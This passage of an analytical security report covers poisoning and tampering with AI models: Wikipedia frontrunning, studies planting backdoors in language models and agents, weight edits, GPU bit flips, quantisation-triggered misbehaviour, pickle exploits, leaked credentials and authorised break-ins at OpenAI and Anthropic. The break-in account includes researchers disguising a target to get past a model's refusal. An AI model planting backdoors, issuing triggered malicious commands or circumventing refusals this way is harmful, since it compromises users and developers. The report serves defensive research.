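Here p is the chance that someone reverts the edit before the snapshot, and b is 1 if the edit comes before the snapshot and 0 if it comes after. They averaged s over all the articles and chose the timing that gave the highest average. By this estimate, if somebody made one malicious edit to every English article, about 6.5% of the articles would enter the snapshot in altered form. This doesn't mean one person could easily control 6.5% of Wikipedia.

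The estimate is cautious in some respects, because the researchers assumed the least favourable snapshot time for each article and allowed only one attempt. But they also assumed that Wikipedia would not block the attacker or limit the number of edits, and they acknowledge that such measures would probably lower the real figure. They made no edits, for ethical reasons, and inferred how quickly volunteers react from 18 months of edit history. For the other languages they studied, the median estimate was 8.2%.

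### What a hash check costs

Carlini and colleagues proposed that publishers add a SHA-256 hash of each image to the index. The downloading program would then discard any image whose hash had changed. This stops an attacker who buys a domain after the publisher has computed the hashes, but it also rejects images that changed for harmless reasons, such as a site resizing or recompressing them.

Rejecting images that no longer match their original hashes can discard much of a dataset. Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset from 2018, has 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of them were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so enforcing the check would have discarded 62% of the images still available. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes to an image, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to pass it.

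Hashes help only if they are checked when the data is downloaded. FaceScrub and PubFig, two older datasets of faces, came with hashes, but for each dataset only one of the six most popular download scripts checked them. After the researchers warned the publishers, six datasets added hashes, and the researchers added an option to check them to img2dataset, the most popular download program. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version still had no hashes.

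Hashes don't help against frontrunning, because the official snapshot already contains the malicious edit and its hash will match. Wikipedia would have to change how it times its snapshots instead. Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so copying articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of them (1 − 2.5/24) from a single malicious edit. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it.

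### How many documents it takes to plant a backdoor

Researchers used to express how much poisoned data an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. This implied that larger models were safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to supply more poisoned text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough.

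The team, which included staff of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and random tokens, in that order. If the backdoor worked, the model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

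The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. They continued training a model with 6.9 billion weights so that a trigger would make it switch from English to German, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat model, to obey harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

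An attacker would still have to get 250 documents into the training data. At a success rate of 6.5%, that would take about 3,850 well-timed Wikipedia edits, which somebody would probably notice. Attackers could more easily publish the documents on their own website, but the developer might not collect them or might filter them out. Souly and colleagues skipped this step by putting the documents directly into the training set.

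The study's main backdoor is also more of a nuisance than a serious threat, and a filter could recognise long runs of random tokens. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The pattern held over a 20-fold range of model sizes, but the largest model tested was far smaller than a frontier model. The researchers also did not put their poisoned models through realistic post-training, which might have removed the backdoor.

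### Backdoors that survive post-training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues directly tested how post-training affects a backdoor planted during pretraining. Several of them work at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme. They trained models on 100 billion tokens of web text, up to 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website.

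The experiment tested two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in ordinary work at that company. For the more effective form of poison at the 0.1% rate, the table shows how often the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

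| Model size | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are higher than they would be for a single attempt because they count at least one success in 32 attempts. If the attempts were independent, an agent with an 8% chance each time would score about 93%. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

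Post-training didn't remove the backdoor. The backdoor's success rate was low after the first stage of training because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. After fine-tuning on that format, the rate rose to 92.0% for the largest model, and two further stages barely changed it.

Ordinary tests would not have detected the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean model, and almost never issued the command without the trigger. Indiscriminate corruption is easier to notice. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) that a model's general performance falls measurably as the share of bad data rises.

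At 0.1%, the poison came to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents. The lowest rate Hu and colleagues tested, 0.0005%, came to 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in those 250 documents, and their largest model still issued the command some of the time. However, they trained only one model for each setting at the lower rates. They also trained every model on the same amount of text, so they didn't test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the training data grows.

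The most effective poison was ordinary prose that described the malicious command as a routine step, for example in a note about a software change. It generally worked better than imitation chat transcripts and is much harder to filter out, since a developer could recognize the transcripts by their format. A set of 100 billion tokens might contain 100 million documents, and a filter that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless documents would flag about 100,000 of them along with a few hundred poisoned ones.

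A signed Merkle root would expose 250 documents that an insider added after the data team signed the dataset, but not 250 that came in from the web before the signing. Provenance records could help trace the web documents to their source, but only after someone discovered the backdoor.

The NSA and its partners recommend checking a dataset for malicious material before storing it. They also suggest that buyers require suppliers to certify that the datasets and models they supply are free of known compromised data. An honest supplier could still sign such a certificate for a model with a backdoor that nobody had found.

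### Editing a finished model

An attacker who can publish a model can alter its weights directly, without touching its training data. In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin altered GPT-J-6B, an open model with about 6 billion weights from the research group EleutherAI. They used an existing editing method to change a single fact, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing. Hugging Face disabled the page after the pair revealed what they had done.

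The edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1% on ToxiGen, a test of recognising hateful text. This is weak evidence that evaluations can't catch such edits, since a test about toxic language is unlikely to reveal a false claim about the moon. But a tester would need to ask about the specific fact that was changed, and the attacker can choose any fact. Huynh and Hardouin worked at Mithril Security, which was developing a product to prove where models come from. They didn't report how many people downloaded the altered model by mistake.

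Comparing the file's hash with that of EleutherAI's original would have exposed the edit immediately, as would a signature check that required EleutherAI's identity.

### Flipping bits in a GPU's memory

Weights can also change after a server has checked and loaded them. Memory chips store bits as electric charge, and reading one row of cells many times in quick succession can flip bits in neighbouring rows. This effect, called Rowhammer, has threatened ordinary processors for more than a decade. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to produce it on a separate NVIDIA graphics card, the A6000, in *GPUHammer*. They flipped eight bits across the four sections of memory they tested.

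One flip can be enough because of how computers store weights. In the common 16-bit format, some bits form an exponent, which sets the size of the number. Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 normally multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. The researchers did this to five image-recognition models and reported the worst result from 50 attempts on each:

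| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after one flip |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% |

The test has 1,000 possible answers, so guessing would score 0.1%. Flipping a less important bit changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

The attack does not change the stored file, so a hash check would reveal it only if the operator hashed the weights in GPU memory, as *Sentry* does, and did so after the flip. An operator would soon notice a model that had stopped working and could easily repair it by reloading the file.

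The attack also required the attacker and the victim to share a GPU, with software that quickly passed freed memory from one to the other. The researchers found no bit flips on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory. NVIDIA's confidential mode gives a whole GPU to one customer, which rules out such sharing.

Error-correcting code (ECC), an optional feature on the A6000, also had to be off. ECC stores extra bits that let the memory controller repair any single flipped bit in a small group. NVIDIA recommended turning it on as the main defence, although doing so slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10%.

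ECC is no longer a sufficient defence on these cards. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) caused about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an A6000 with ECC off, compared with 16 in the 2025 experiment. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same group. ECC can detect two but not repair them, and three may go unnoticed. With ECC on, the A6000 had an unrepairable error about once an hour, and each one forced a reset.

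The researchers also showed that an ordinary user could gain administrator rights even with ECC on, partly because the GPU keeps working for about 10 milliseconds after it detects an error. An attacker with those rights might be able to copy or replace the weights, which is far more serious than reducing the model's accuracy. The researchers tested four workstation cards from one generation, three of them rented from a cloud provider that didn't let them turn ECC on. Their results don't cover the data-centre GPUs that developers use for their largest models.

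### The search for real cases

None of these experiments can show how often such attacks happen, because the researchers supplied the poisoned data or flipped the bits themselves. Carlini and colleagues also looked for real cases of split-view poisoning by searching for domains whose owner and images had both changed. They found one among the Conceptual Captions 3M domains with more than ten images, and its new owner was using it to show advertisements.

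LAION-400M was harder to search because, by August 2022, 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains had at least one altered image. The researchers examined a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. They would have missed an attacker who had bought a small domain outside that sample. The search also covered only two image datasets, so it provides no estimate of how common poisoned text or altered weights are.

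## Measurements of public model repositories and serving systems

To find out how many real systems are exposed, researchers count files on model hubs, secrets in public code, and servers that respond to requests from anyone. Most of the recent counts cover popular public files from 2025 and 2026.

### Why a signature on the original doesn't cover the copy

People who run open models on their own computers rarely run the file the developer released. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, too much for an ordinary computer's memory. At 4 bits it takes up about 35 gigabytes, plus some overhead. Quantisation makes this smaller copy by dividing the weights into blocks, choosing a step size (the scale) for each block, and rounding each weight to a whole number of steps. With a scale of 0.05, the weights 0.31, −0.12 and 0.05 are stored as 6, −2 and 1. When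 the model runs, the computer multiplies these numbers by the scale to get 0.30, −0.10 and 0.05.

Many of these copies use GGUF, the file format used by llama.cpp and Ollama, two free programs for running models locally. Someone other than the model's developer usually makes the copy. Hugging Face (2026) observes that individuals and small groups who quantise and redistribute models now influence a meaningful part of what typical users can run.

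Quantising a model changes its hash, so the developer's signature doesn't cover the quantised copy. The converter can sign the copy, but a dishonest converter could add a backdoor and the signature would still be valid. To confirm that a copy is faithful, somebody has to repeat the conversion from the signed original and compare hashes, which requires knowing exactly how the converter did it.

Liu and Tsai measured how often publishers disclose enough for this in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. They examined one file from each and looked for four things:

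- the original weights
- any calibration file, which tells the conversion program which weights matter most
- the version of the conversion program
- the environment in which someone compiled that program, such as the compiler, the processor type and the arithmetic settings

None of the 198 repositories recorded enough to rebuild the file exactly, because none recorded the environment.

This zero measures only disclosure, so the files may still be rebuildable. GGUF has no field for the environment, so no file could have passed on its own. Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards (the descriptions that publishers write), of which 19 listed the llama.cpp release but none listed a compiler or processor type. The original weights and any calibration file were publicly available for 148 of the 198. That figure is an upper bound because it includes fine-tuned models for which the parent's weights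 were accepted in place of the model's own. It falls to 111 if the repository itself must contain full-precision weights in GGUF.

### Rebuilding eight files

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files, a 4-bit and an 8-bit copy from each of four repositories. Using only what the model cards disclosed, they reproduced one of the eight. They then supplied two missing settings. One is the list of layers that keep more bits than the file's label indicates, which they read from the published file. The other controls how the compiler handles a × b + c. A processor can round after the multiplication and after the addition, or only once at the end. The results may differ in the last digit, which occasionally leads the program to choose a different scale for a block.

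With both settings, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on an x86 processor, the type Intel and AMD make. Five matched on an Apple computer with an arm64 processor. Two of the three files that failed there differed only in how they encode blocks of zeros. The third failed on both machines. It came from an older release of llama.cpp, which adapts its arithmetic to the processor it is compiled on.

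All four repositories belong to one publisher, so the trial doesn't give a success rate for the other 194. The researchers say only that at least three of the 198 sampled files can be rebuilt by guessing the environment.

Calibration files caused another problem. When the researchers recomputed one from the same text, none of its 186 entries exactly matched the original. The entries typically differed by about 0.0055%, yet using the recomputed file changed 141 of the model's 335 weight arrays. Publishers therefore need to release the calibration file itself.

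The arithmetic problem is easier to fix. In a separate test, telling the compiler to round twice produced identical files on both processors for all four formats. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, barely changed, from 10.744 to 10.750. As of September 2026, llama.cpp had not made this the default.

A verifier that accepts near matches can miss tampering. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, up to about two million small, scattered changes could pass as harmless differences between compilers. A targeted attacker needs far fewer. Liu and Tsai made small edits to a single row of weights that got the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and their statistical checks did not detect the edits.

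Spot checks are also likely to miss small edits. If an attacker has altered m of a file's N blocks and the verifier rebuilds k blocks chosen at random, the chance of finding an altered one is at most km/N. If one block in a million-block file is altered, a verifier that rebuilds 1,000 blocks has a 0.1% chance of finding it.

An exact match doesn't prove that a copy works, either. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) reports quantised files in public registries that simply don't function.

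### Mind the Gap

Exact rebuilding assumes that the original is harmless. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, showed how an attacker can exploit an honest converter:

1. The attacker fine-tunes a model to misbehave.
2. The attacker estimates how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value. In the example above, 0.31 and 0.29 both become 6.
3. The attacker trains the model to behave well again, keeping every weight within its range, and publishes it.
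4. Somebody quantises the model. Rounding largely undoes the repair, and the misbehaviour returns.

GGUF's main formats make step 2 harder because the program sets each scale from a whole block of weights, so changing one weight can affect how others round. Egashira and colleagues froze the weights that matter most for the scale and let the others, roughly 75 to 82% of the total, move only towards their rounded values. This usually preserves the rounding.

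The tests covered three models and nine GGUF formats. In the headline results, quantised models wrote insecure code 88.7 percentage points more often than the full-precision versions. The gap was 85.0 points for inserting content chosen by the attacker and 30.1 points for refusing harmless requests.

Anyone who rebuilds such a copy gets the same malicious file, so the hashes match and the signature on the original is valid. A company that plans to run a quantised copy should therefore run its safety tests on that copy. The attack may take some skill to reproduce. In a preliminary run, Liu and Tsai did not get the published code to work on a model with half a billion weights. Neither experiment shows how many models on public hubs contain such an attack.

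### Checking a model as a server downloads it

Copying a model to a server creates another chance to substitute the file. Many companies run their models on Kubernetes, which starts programs across many machines and adds copies when demand rises. In a July 2026 study, Kliukovkin timed how long a new copy took to answer its first request with model files totalling 2, 14 or 140 gigabytes.

The fastest method packaged the model as a container image, which Kubernetes can keep on the machine for reuse. If the machine already had the image, a 140-gigabyte model was ready in 11.7 seconds. KServe's ordinary method, which downloads the model from cloud storage every time, took 40.7 minutes. On a machine that had never held the model, the container image was slower, taking 76 minutes compared with 39, because the machine writes the image to disk and then unpacks it.

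These are medians of five runs on one rented machine with a fairly slow disk. The files were mostly random filler around a tiny real model, so the times don't include loading a large model onto GPUs. Kliukovkin also wrote the software for the fastest method, but published the test code and raw data so others can repeat the comparison.

The delivery method also determines where a company can check the model. Kubernetes can inspect a request to start a program before the program runs. That request can include the hash of a container image, but for a model in cloud storage it contains only an address. Somebody could change the file at that address before the download begins, so inspecting the request cannot verify the bytes that will arrive.

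Kliukovkin therefore proposes checking the model inside the storage initializer, the part of KServe that downloads it. In strict mode, the server would not start if the hash was wrong, the signature was missing or the checking program had crashed. If unsigned models were allowed, an attacker who controlled the storage could avoid the check by deleting the signature. A second mode would start the server anyway and log a warning, which helps during a changeover but provides no protection.

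Hashing during the download costs almost nothing, as described earlier, but Kliukovkin hasn't measured the cost of checking signatures.

### How many models have signatures

A strict server can only verify models that are signed, and few public models were signed when researchers last counted. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reported that outsiders couldn't independently check even those signatures because Hugging Face did not expose its users' public keys.

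Both studies predate the 2025 signing format that NVIDIA now uses. OpenSSF reports that Google's Kaggle has also tried a prototype that signs models automatically when people upload them. Announcements like these don't show what share of models is now signed.

Publishers also disclose little about where their models come from. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the records of 1,922,385 Hugging Face models, both popular and obscure. Only 7.1% listed a training dataset in the standard field, and 29.6% listed a base model. Some publishers may give these details in prose instead, and some models are not based on another model.

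Signatures can also go unread. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested six models that install research software for users. In 2,114 trials, the assistants opened signatures or similar records 16 times and verified none of them. The most expensive model opened no such records in 50 trials. The study covers software packages rather than model weights, but it supports Kliukovkin's case for building the check into the program that downloads the files.

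### Model files that can run code

Loading a model file can also run malicious code. Python, the main language of machine learning, can save objects in a format called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out when somebody loads the file. Some instructions import and call functions. A legitimate file uses them to reconstruct the model, but a malicious one can use them to run commands on the user's computer. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists several other ways of saving models with the same weakness.

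Safetensors was designed so that loading a model does not run code from the file. A safetensors file contains only data: the name, shape and position of each array of weights, followed by the numbers. GGUF works on the same principle. Neither format protects a user if the loader has a flaw, or if the user agrees to run a separate program that came with the model.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted pickle files in 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found 9,544 such files in 929 of the repositories (9.3%). The search covered 13 file types that might contain pickle, so the other 91% of repositories may not all use safetensors.

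*PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an estimate that 80% of open models used pickle in 2023. The later figure of 9% covers only new and popular repositories, so the two figures don't show that pickle use fell by that much. Old models remain in use, and *PickleFuzzer* also cites a rise in monthly downloads of pickle repositories from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025. But many repositories offer both pickle and another format, and a repository's download total doesn't show which file people loaded. *PickleBall* (2025) counted 1.70 billion monthly downloads of repositories that offer both.

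Finding a pickle file is much easier than deciding whether it is malicious. Of the files in the 2026 count, Hugging Face's scanner had marked 21 as unsafe. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21, along with 685 pickle files that had no valid scan result, and found nothing malicious. But they did not inspect the 8,838 files that the scanner had labelled "safe" or "caution", so they would have missed any attack that fooled the scanner.

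They then ran three scanners on those 706 harmless files and nine attacks built by researchers. Seven packaged the pickle data in a way that the real loading software could unpack but the scanners couldn't. The other two used a weakness that Qin and colleagues had discovered.

| Scanner | Files it managed to scan | False alarms among harmless files scanned | Seven packaging attacks | Two new attacks |
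|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.8% | 4.2% | Could not scan | Missed both |
| PickleScan (used by Hugging Face) | 97.5% | 25.4% | Could not scan | Flagged both |
| Fickling | 98.3% | 99.6% | Could not scan | Could not scan |

False alarms at this rate make a scanner's warnings hard to act on. If 10 of 10,000 similar files were malicious and PickleScan caught all 10, it would also flag about 2,500 harmless ones. Users who see that many warnings will probably start ignoring them.

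Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, traces what a file would do with each suspicious function and uses a language model to judge the result. It missed none of 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. However, the researchers also built the test collection, which included the attacks that had motivated the scanner's design. Even for similar files, catching all 92 is consistent with a true miss rate of about 3%.

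A stricter approach lets the loader call only functions on an approved list. This can block an attack that no scanner recognises, but it also blocks some legitimate models. Qin and colleagues report that *PickleBall*'s loader refused 51 of 252 harmless models in *PickleBall*'s own evaluation. Safetensors avoids this trade-off for any model that a publisher can convert, if the publisher also removes the old pickle file.

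### Credentials in public code

An attacker with a publisher's credential may not need to hide anything in a file format. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28,649,024 new secrets, such as passwords and keys, in public GitHub commits in 2025. GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services that year, 81% more than in 2024.

GitGuardian sells tools for finding secrets, and its totals depend on what those tools recognise. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions that such a figure is not a complete count and that a detected credential may no longer work. GitGuardian reports an overall increase of 34% from about 21 million secrets in 2024, but its report a year earlier put the 2024 total at 23.8 million, which would make the increase 21%.

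*Your Space is My Zone* (2026), a smaller study, looked directly at AI applications by examining the container images of those hosted on Hugging Face and on Replicate, another hosting service. It found 357 different leaked tokens on Hugging Face, even though that service scans for secrets, and 393 on Replicate. One official Replicate application contained an access token for Replicate's own Hugging Face account, and the same token appeared in 76 other applications.

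The damage from a leaked token depends on its permissions. In 2023, according to *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, any member of a Hugging Face organisation with write access could change every model the organisation owned. One careless member could therefore expose all of them, which is what least privilege is supposed to prevent.

### Model servers open to the internet

Some servers require no credential. Ollama has no built-in login, so anyone who can reach its interface can run, copy or delete the models on it. An ordinary installation accepts connections only from the same computer, but the official container image, started in the standard way, accepts them from any address unless a firewall blocks them.

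In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for Ollama servers from 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2026, and have data for 362 of the 365 days. They found 10,473 servers on the first day and 16,059 on the last. Over the year they saw 152,137 different addresses. About a quarter appeared on only one day, and 4.4% appeared on at least 180 days. The yearly total may overstate the number of machines, since a machine can change its address.

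Xu and colleagues cite an industry scan that reported more than 175,000 exposed servers. That is close to their own total for the year but over ten times their highest count for any single day, so a count of exposed servers is hard to interpret without knowing the period it covers.

Daily scans also showed that operators seldom fix exposed servers. Across five known login-bypass flaws, only 0.43% to 2.90% of affected addresses had moved to a fixed version by the end of the study. The share of servers running a version with such a flaw fell from 61% to 41% in two months, mostly because old servers disappeared and new ones arrived with newer software.

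The most common model on these servers was a small open model with 135 million weights, which anyone can download legally. For most of the servers, the risk is that strangers use the owner's computing power, delete models or exploit a flaw to take over the machine. Theft of secret weights is a concern only where the owner has put a private model on one.

### What public samples miss

Each of these counts covers whatever outsiders can see, and each misses something different:

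| Study | Sample | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Tsai | 198 popular GGUF repositories on one hub | Other formats, less popular copies, conversions inside companies |
| Qin and colleagues | New Hugging Face repositories with over 1,000 monthly downloads | Older models, obscure uploads, files removed before the count |
| GitGuardian | Public changes to code on GitHub | Secrets its tools don't recognise, most private code |
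| Xu and colleagues | Servers answering on Ollama's usual port | Other serving software, other ports, servers behind a firewall |

Sampling by popularity suits Liu and Tsai's question because it shows what many people run. It is less useful for finding malicious uploads, since an attacker may imitate a well-known model under a new name with few downloads.

The largest gap in these measurements is the AI laboratories that keep their weights private. Their checkpoints, access rules and internal signatures don't appear on any hub, and a hobbyist's open Ollama server doesn't show how a laboratory guards its cluster. Private systems may not be safer. Briefly's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports that GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal code repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Developers may be less careful with code that they expect only colleagues to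 read. But companies that let GitGuardian scan their private code are not a random sample, and the figures don't cover AI laboratories separately.

Findings about how a program works apply to laboratories better than these percentages do. A laboratory that loads pickle files without restrictions, or uses KServe's ordinary downloads without adding a check, has the same weakness as a public user of that software.

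## Authorised break-ins at AI companies and cloud services

Security testers can examine private systems that are missing from public counts. Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which set rules for outsiders who look for flaws and pay them for useful reports. In July and October 2026, two security start-ups used AI models to get into internal systems at OpenAI and Anthropic, both times through software made by another company. "Authorised" describes these cases only loosely, since OpenAI says part of the work fell outside its programme and Anthropic says its testers broke the rules.

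### From OpenAI's help forum to its code

Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) describes how three researchers got from OpenAI's public help forum to a private code repository in under 72 hours. The forum runs on Discourse, software from an outside company, and visitors can log in with their OpenAI account (single sign-on).

The researchers began on 23 July by studying how Discourse handles uploaded images. On 25 July, a flaw in an image-processing library gave them control of the forum's server, where they found forum users' login tokens. ChatGPT accepted the same tokens, according to *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Mint. Some of the tokens belonged to OpenAI employees, one of whom had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's GitHub account, where it keeps code. The researchers could then give Codex instructions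 as that employee.

The flaw in OpenAI's shared login mattered more than the one in the forum because, as Hacktron points out, control of any service using that login would have led to the same accounts. OpenAI has not publicly described the login flaw, according to The Hacker News, but the company said it had narrowed the permissions on the forum's sign-in tokens and revoked the affected tokens and sessions. That fix suggests a failure of least privilege, since a help forum needs only a token that identifies the visitor.

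Hacktron submitted its report between 08:00 and 10:00 UTC on 25 July, and OpenAI confirmed a fix at 22:49, roughly 14 hours later by Hacktron's count. The researchers took over the employee's account between 13:30 and 15:30 to show how much access the flaw allowed. The flaw was therefore still exploitable at least three and a half hours after the first report.

The attack on OpenAI took a few days of work by an AI agent and a few hours of work by people. Claude Opus 4.8 had failed to produce a reliable attack on the forum software, but Opus 5, which Anthropic released on the evening of 24 July, succeeded within hours. Opus 5 refused to attack a remote server until the researchers disguised the target. Hacktron says skilled people still had to guide the work.

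Hacktron spent less than $3,000 on AI models over a two-month project that targeted Slack, Meta and other companies as well as OpenAI. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) wrongly gives this as the cost of breaking into OpenAI alone. OpenAI paid a bounty of $6,500 on 1 September. It said that its programme explicitly excluded testing of the forum and that the award was only for the flaw on its own side.

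### How much code the researchers saw

Press accounts made the access sound broad. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* reports that the researchers "were able to access OpenAI’s massive private codebase". Mint says they could read files in it through ChatGPT. Hacktron says they demonstrated their access without looking at any internal code. They had Codex propose adding the team's name to a documentation file through a pull request, which takes effect only if somebody accepts it. OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of code changes and of metadata (information about the files) in private repositories.

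Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between what the researchers could have read and what they did read. But "limited reads" of code changes are hard to reconcile with having no access to internal code. Codex may have looked things up in the repository while preparing the proposal, and GitHub would have logged those lookups even if no person saw the results. Outsiders would need the logs to settle the question.

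People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Journal that the repository holds the methods that make the company's models faster and more efficient, but probably not the weights. A thief could have given a rival valuable knowledge, but probably not a working model. Nobody accepted the proposed change, so the employee's account alone did not let the researchers alter the main code. Copying code would not have required a second person's approval.

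The test proves that an attacker could get from a public forum to private code. The researchers stopped once they had their proof, so the test can't show whether an attacker could also have reached the weights. Only OpenAI's records could show whether anyone had used the login flaw before them.

In the wider project, the researchers sent thousands of images to their targets and repeatedly crashed the programs that processed them, yet they knew of only one company, Shopify, that had noticed. Others may have noticed without telling them. Even so, this is discouraging for any defence that relies on spotting an intruder during a slow theft, such as limits on outgoing traffic.

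BeyondTrust's *How Command Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Leads to GitHub Token Compromise* describes another, earlier flaw in how Codex connects to GitHub, which BeyondTrust's team reported on 16 December 2025. Codex failed to check some of the text it received from GitHub, so an attacker could run commands in the agent's working environment and, according to SecurityWeek, retrieve authentication tokens. OpenAI issued a first fix seven days after the report and added further protection until 30 January 2026.

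The two flaws had different causes, but both exposed the access that a coding agent needs. Each employee who connects an agent to the repository creates another way to reach the code, so the company has to limit what the agent can read as well as what the employee can read.

### Anthropic's business software

In early October 2026, Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), told Anthropic that it had entered the company's internal systems. The Washington Post published the story on 26 October after seeing a draft of Cathedral's report. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, human researchers tried for a few days without success. Cathedral then used AI agents, which found a way in through flaws in other companies' business software in less than 12 hours.

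The 12 hours therefore leave out the earlier attempts. UA.News' *Cathedral accessed Anthropic data in under 12 hours* reports that, according to Anthropic, the testers spent several days trying to get into its own software before they turned to outside business tools. Testers seldom publicise their failures, so this is useful evidence that Anthropic's own software was harder to break into. The evidence is weak, though, because a foreign intelligence agency could keep trying for months.

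The two companies describe the break-in differently. The table draws on press summaries, the fullest of them by Inc. Russia.

| | Cathedral's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents reached | Meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about advanced models | A "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, with contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners |
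| Conduct | Kept access to a minimum, following industry practice | Did not disclose all its activity, as the programme requires |
| Importance | A warning to every American company | Exaggerated as a matter of national security |

Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not confirm the kinds of information on Cathedral's list. Anthropic names the systems rather than their contents, which sounds milder, but both descriptions could be accurate, since a personnel system would normally contain salaries and job offers. Anthropic also says that nobody reached its source code, its model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

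Both companies have a reason to slant their accounts. Cathedral, which investors value at $1.4 billion, sells AI-based security to the US government and to companies. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The closest to an independent check was a review of the findings for the Post by Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition. He considered them serious and thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. Other experts can't repeat the test because the names of the suppliers and the details of the flaws remain secret.

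Anthropic said its monitoring "flagged some of Cathedral's activity" before the report arrived, and that it shut off access the same day. It informed federal officials, found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws, and switched off the affected services until the suppliers confirmed repairs. Hacktron describes worse results for most of its targets, although "some" implies that Anthropic's monitoring missed the rest of the activity.

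Infobae objects that detecting an intruder is not the same as stopping one, since the agents still had time to reach salaries and transcripts. How much this matters depends on how much data the intruder wants. A salary list takes seconds to copy. In 12 hours, a thief with an unrestricted connection of one gigabit per second could send out 5.4 terabytes, more than five copies of the one-terabyte model in the earlier example. A limit of one megabit per second would cut that to 5.4 gigabytes, about half a per cent of one copy. A company that needs most of a day to respond can therefore protect its weights with a traffic limit, but not its personnel files.

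Infobae also argues that every AI laboratory is in effect two companies, one that guards its models in a vault and another that pays salaries and sells licences with the same tools as any other business. It concludes that the vault withstood the recent incidents. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because Hacktron chose to stop at the code repository and the published accounts do not show Cathedral trying to get from the business systems to the weights. The separation may well be strong, but these tests did not measure it. Personnel records and internal messages could also help an intruder decide whom to impersonate next.

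### Bigger rewards and wider tests

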